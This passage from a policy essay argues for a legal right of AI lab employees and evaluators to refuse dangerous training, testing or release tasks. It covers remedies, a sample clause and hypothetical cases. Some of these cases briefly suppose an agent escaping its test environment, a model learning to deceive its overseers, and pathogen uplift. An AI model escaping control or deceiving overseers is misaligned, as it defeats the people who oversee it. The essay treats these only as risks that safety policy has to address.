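Even so, an informed replacement could start a dangerous test within the hour unless the task was paused. If nobody could do the task until the two investigators reported, or for at most three working days, the evaluator's concern would almost always be settled before the test. The delay would rarely matter to a training run that takes months. Kodama and Chen note that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before its release. A three-day pause and a ten-day outside review would both fit into that period.

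### When a refusal leaves the public less safe

The most serious objection is that if evaluators refuse to test an agent, the company might release it untested, which could harm the public more than a slightly risky test would have. Refusals on grounds of conscience raise the same problem.

A drafter can reduce this risk in two ways. The clause can require anyone who refuses a task to name a change that would make it acceptable, which turns the refusal into a request for a safer test. It can also bar the company from releasing a model while a refusal is holding up a test that the company's own framework requires. A company in a hurry might otherwise welcome the refusal, but this rule gives it a strong reason to repair the environment.

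The right to refuse should not cover guarding a model's weights or shutting down a misbehaving agent. Canada's exception for refusals that endanger others would apply to both tasks, but an AI clause should name them so that nobody has to argue about them in an emergency.

Staff who refuse should also have to hand over whatever a colleague needs to do the task safely. This reduces their leverage, but a replacement who doesn't know about a fault in the safeguards is more dangerous than one who does.

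### What remedy follows

The Senate bill's remedies would work almost unchanged for refusals. An employee would complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department did not make a final decision within 180 days. She would only have to show that her protected act contributed to the punishment. If she won, she would get her job back, with double back pay and compensation. No contract or arbitration clause could take these rights away.

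This list leaves out equity, which matters to a well-paid researcher. Gitau and colleagues report that courts haven't settled whether employees can recover unvested shares, and they want the bill to explicitly allow it. They would also have the law presume retaliation when an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of a protected act, unless the employer proves otherwise. Canada goes further by treating a complaint over the exercise of the right to refuse as evidence of a violation, which the employer must disprove.

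Quick relief also matters, because a researcher who wins after three years returns to a company that has released several more generations of models. SB 53 lets a court order temporary relief once there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and Markey's bill allows temporary reinstatement during a lawsuit. Either rule would help the evaluator more than a large award later.

Penalties have to scale with the size of the company. The U.S. Senate health care bill allows statutory damages of $5,000 to $20,000 for each punished override, which an AI developer would hardly notice. Gitau and colleagues propose a penalty of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue, which would be at most $50 million for a company with $5 billion in annual revenue.

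### A sample clause

The following text is an illustration that combines these choices. It is not part of any bill.

1. An employee, contractor or outside evaluator may refuse to train, test, release or give access to a frontier model, or may insist on a named safeguard, if he or she reasonably believes that doing the task as ordered would create a substantial and specific danger.
2. "Danger" means a risk of death or serious injury to anyone, of theft of the model's weights, or of the model escaping its developer's control, if nobody could reliably prevent the harm once the task had begun.
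3. No employer may make a person sign a statement about a model's safety that he or she does not believe.
4. A person who refuses a task must immediately give the employer written reasons, name a change that would remove the danger, and hand over what a colleague needs to do the task safely. Nobody may use this section to refuse to guard, monitor or shut down a model.
5. The employer must investigate with the person present. If they still disagree, a manager and a non-manager must report in writing within three working days of the refusal. Until then, nobody may do the task. Later refusals over the same danger do not extend this period.
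6. If the person still refuses, an independent technical body must decide within ten working days whether the danger exists. Meanwhile, the employer may give the task to a qualified colleague who has read the refusal and the report. If the body finds a danger, anyone may refuse the task until the employer removes it. If it finds none, the right to refuse that task ends.
7. An employer may not release a model while a test that its safety framework requires remains undone because of a refusal.
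8. The person keeps the same pay, share vesting and duties, apart from the refused task. No employer or developer may punish a refusal under this section, even if the belief proves mistaken, but an employer may discipline a person who knew that there was no danger.

A real statute would also need definitions, the remedies described above and a rule for companies too small to have a safety committee.

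### The three cases under the sample clause

The clause fits the evaluator's case best. An agent that leaves the test environment has escaped its developer's control, so the evaluator doesn't need to show that anybody would be injured. He can point to a specific fault and name a network check as the required change. If the check finds an open connection, the company closes it and he runs the test. If a competent colleague shows him that the network is sealed, he can no longer reasonably believe the test is dangerous and has to run it.

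The trainer's fear that the model will learn to deceive its overseers is probably still too vague. She has a better claim about theft if she can identify a weakness, such as too many accounts being able to copy the weights, and propose a fix. Her company would reply that it can improve security during the run. She could answer that engineers save copies of the weights throughout training, so a thief could steal them before the run ends. The technical body might side with the company, and a colleague would then launch the run. But she would still have her job, and her written warning would be on record if the weights were later stolen.

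The signature rule is the deployer's main protection, because it stops the company from making her approve the model, whatever her colleagues think of the test results. If she also refuses to prepare the release, she must point to a specific danger, such as results showing that the model helps with a particular step in making a pathogen. Her claim is strong if the company plans to publish the weights, but doubtful if it can monitor how customers use the model and withdraw it. In that case, another manager will probably sign after reading her reasons. The company can't transfer her for refusing, so she keeps her authority over the next release.

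The clause doesn't help a researcher who thinks nobody should build such models, because she can't name a change that would satisfy her. She would need a right of conscience like the one DeepMind's organizers want.

### Company policy, contract or statute

A company could adopt most of the sample clause now. It could choose the investigators, hire an outside expert as the technical body and adjust the time limits after the first few refusals more easily than a legislature could. According to Kodama and Chen, companies that sign the European code already accept some related duties. They commit to letting staff challenge decisions about risk and to not retaliating against those who report serious risks to the authorities.

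An employer can usually withdraw or ignore its own policy, and it would be most tempted to do so when a refusal was expensive. State law now offers a partial solution. If a company puts its refusal procedure in its published safety framework, breaking the procedure breaches the framework, and the state can penalize that. A California employee who reported the breach would also have protection under section 1102.5. But an employee couldn't sue over the breach under New York's act, and the company could still remove the procedure if it published an explanation.

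| Form | Whom it covers | Who can enforce it | Whether the company can withdraw it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company's own staff | Usually nobody | Yes |
| Policy in a published safety framework | Staff of large developers | The state | Yes, with published reasons |
| Individual or union contract | Those whose contracts include it | The employee or the union | No, while the contract lasts |
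| Statute | Everyone it defines | The employee and the government | No |

A contractual right is stronger, but only people with bargaining power can get one. Senior researchers might negotiate a refusal term when they join, but freelance testers and content reviewers almost certainly couldn't. A contract at one company also doesn't address the fear that a rival will gain from the delay a refusal causes, whereas a statute imposes the same small delays on every developer it covers.

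The statute would take longest, but a legislature could start with a much shorter text than the sample clause. California could amend the employee section of SB 53 to forbid retaliation against a covered employee for refusing to take part in the dangerous activities she may already report. The existing rules on proof, temporary court orders and lawyers' fees would apply to refusals too. The amendment would help the deployer, because the feared harm meets the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The danger the evaluator fears would usually be too small, and the trainer isn't a covered employee, so both would need the wider version.
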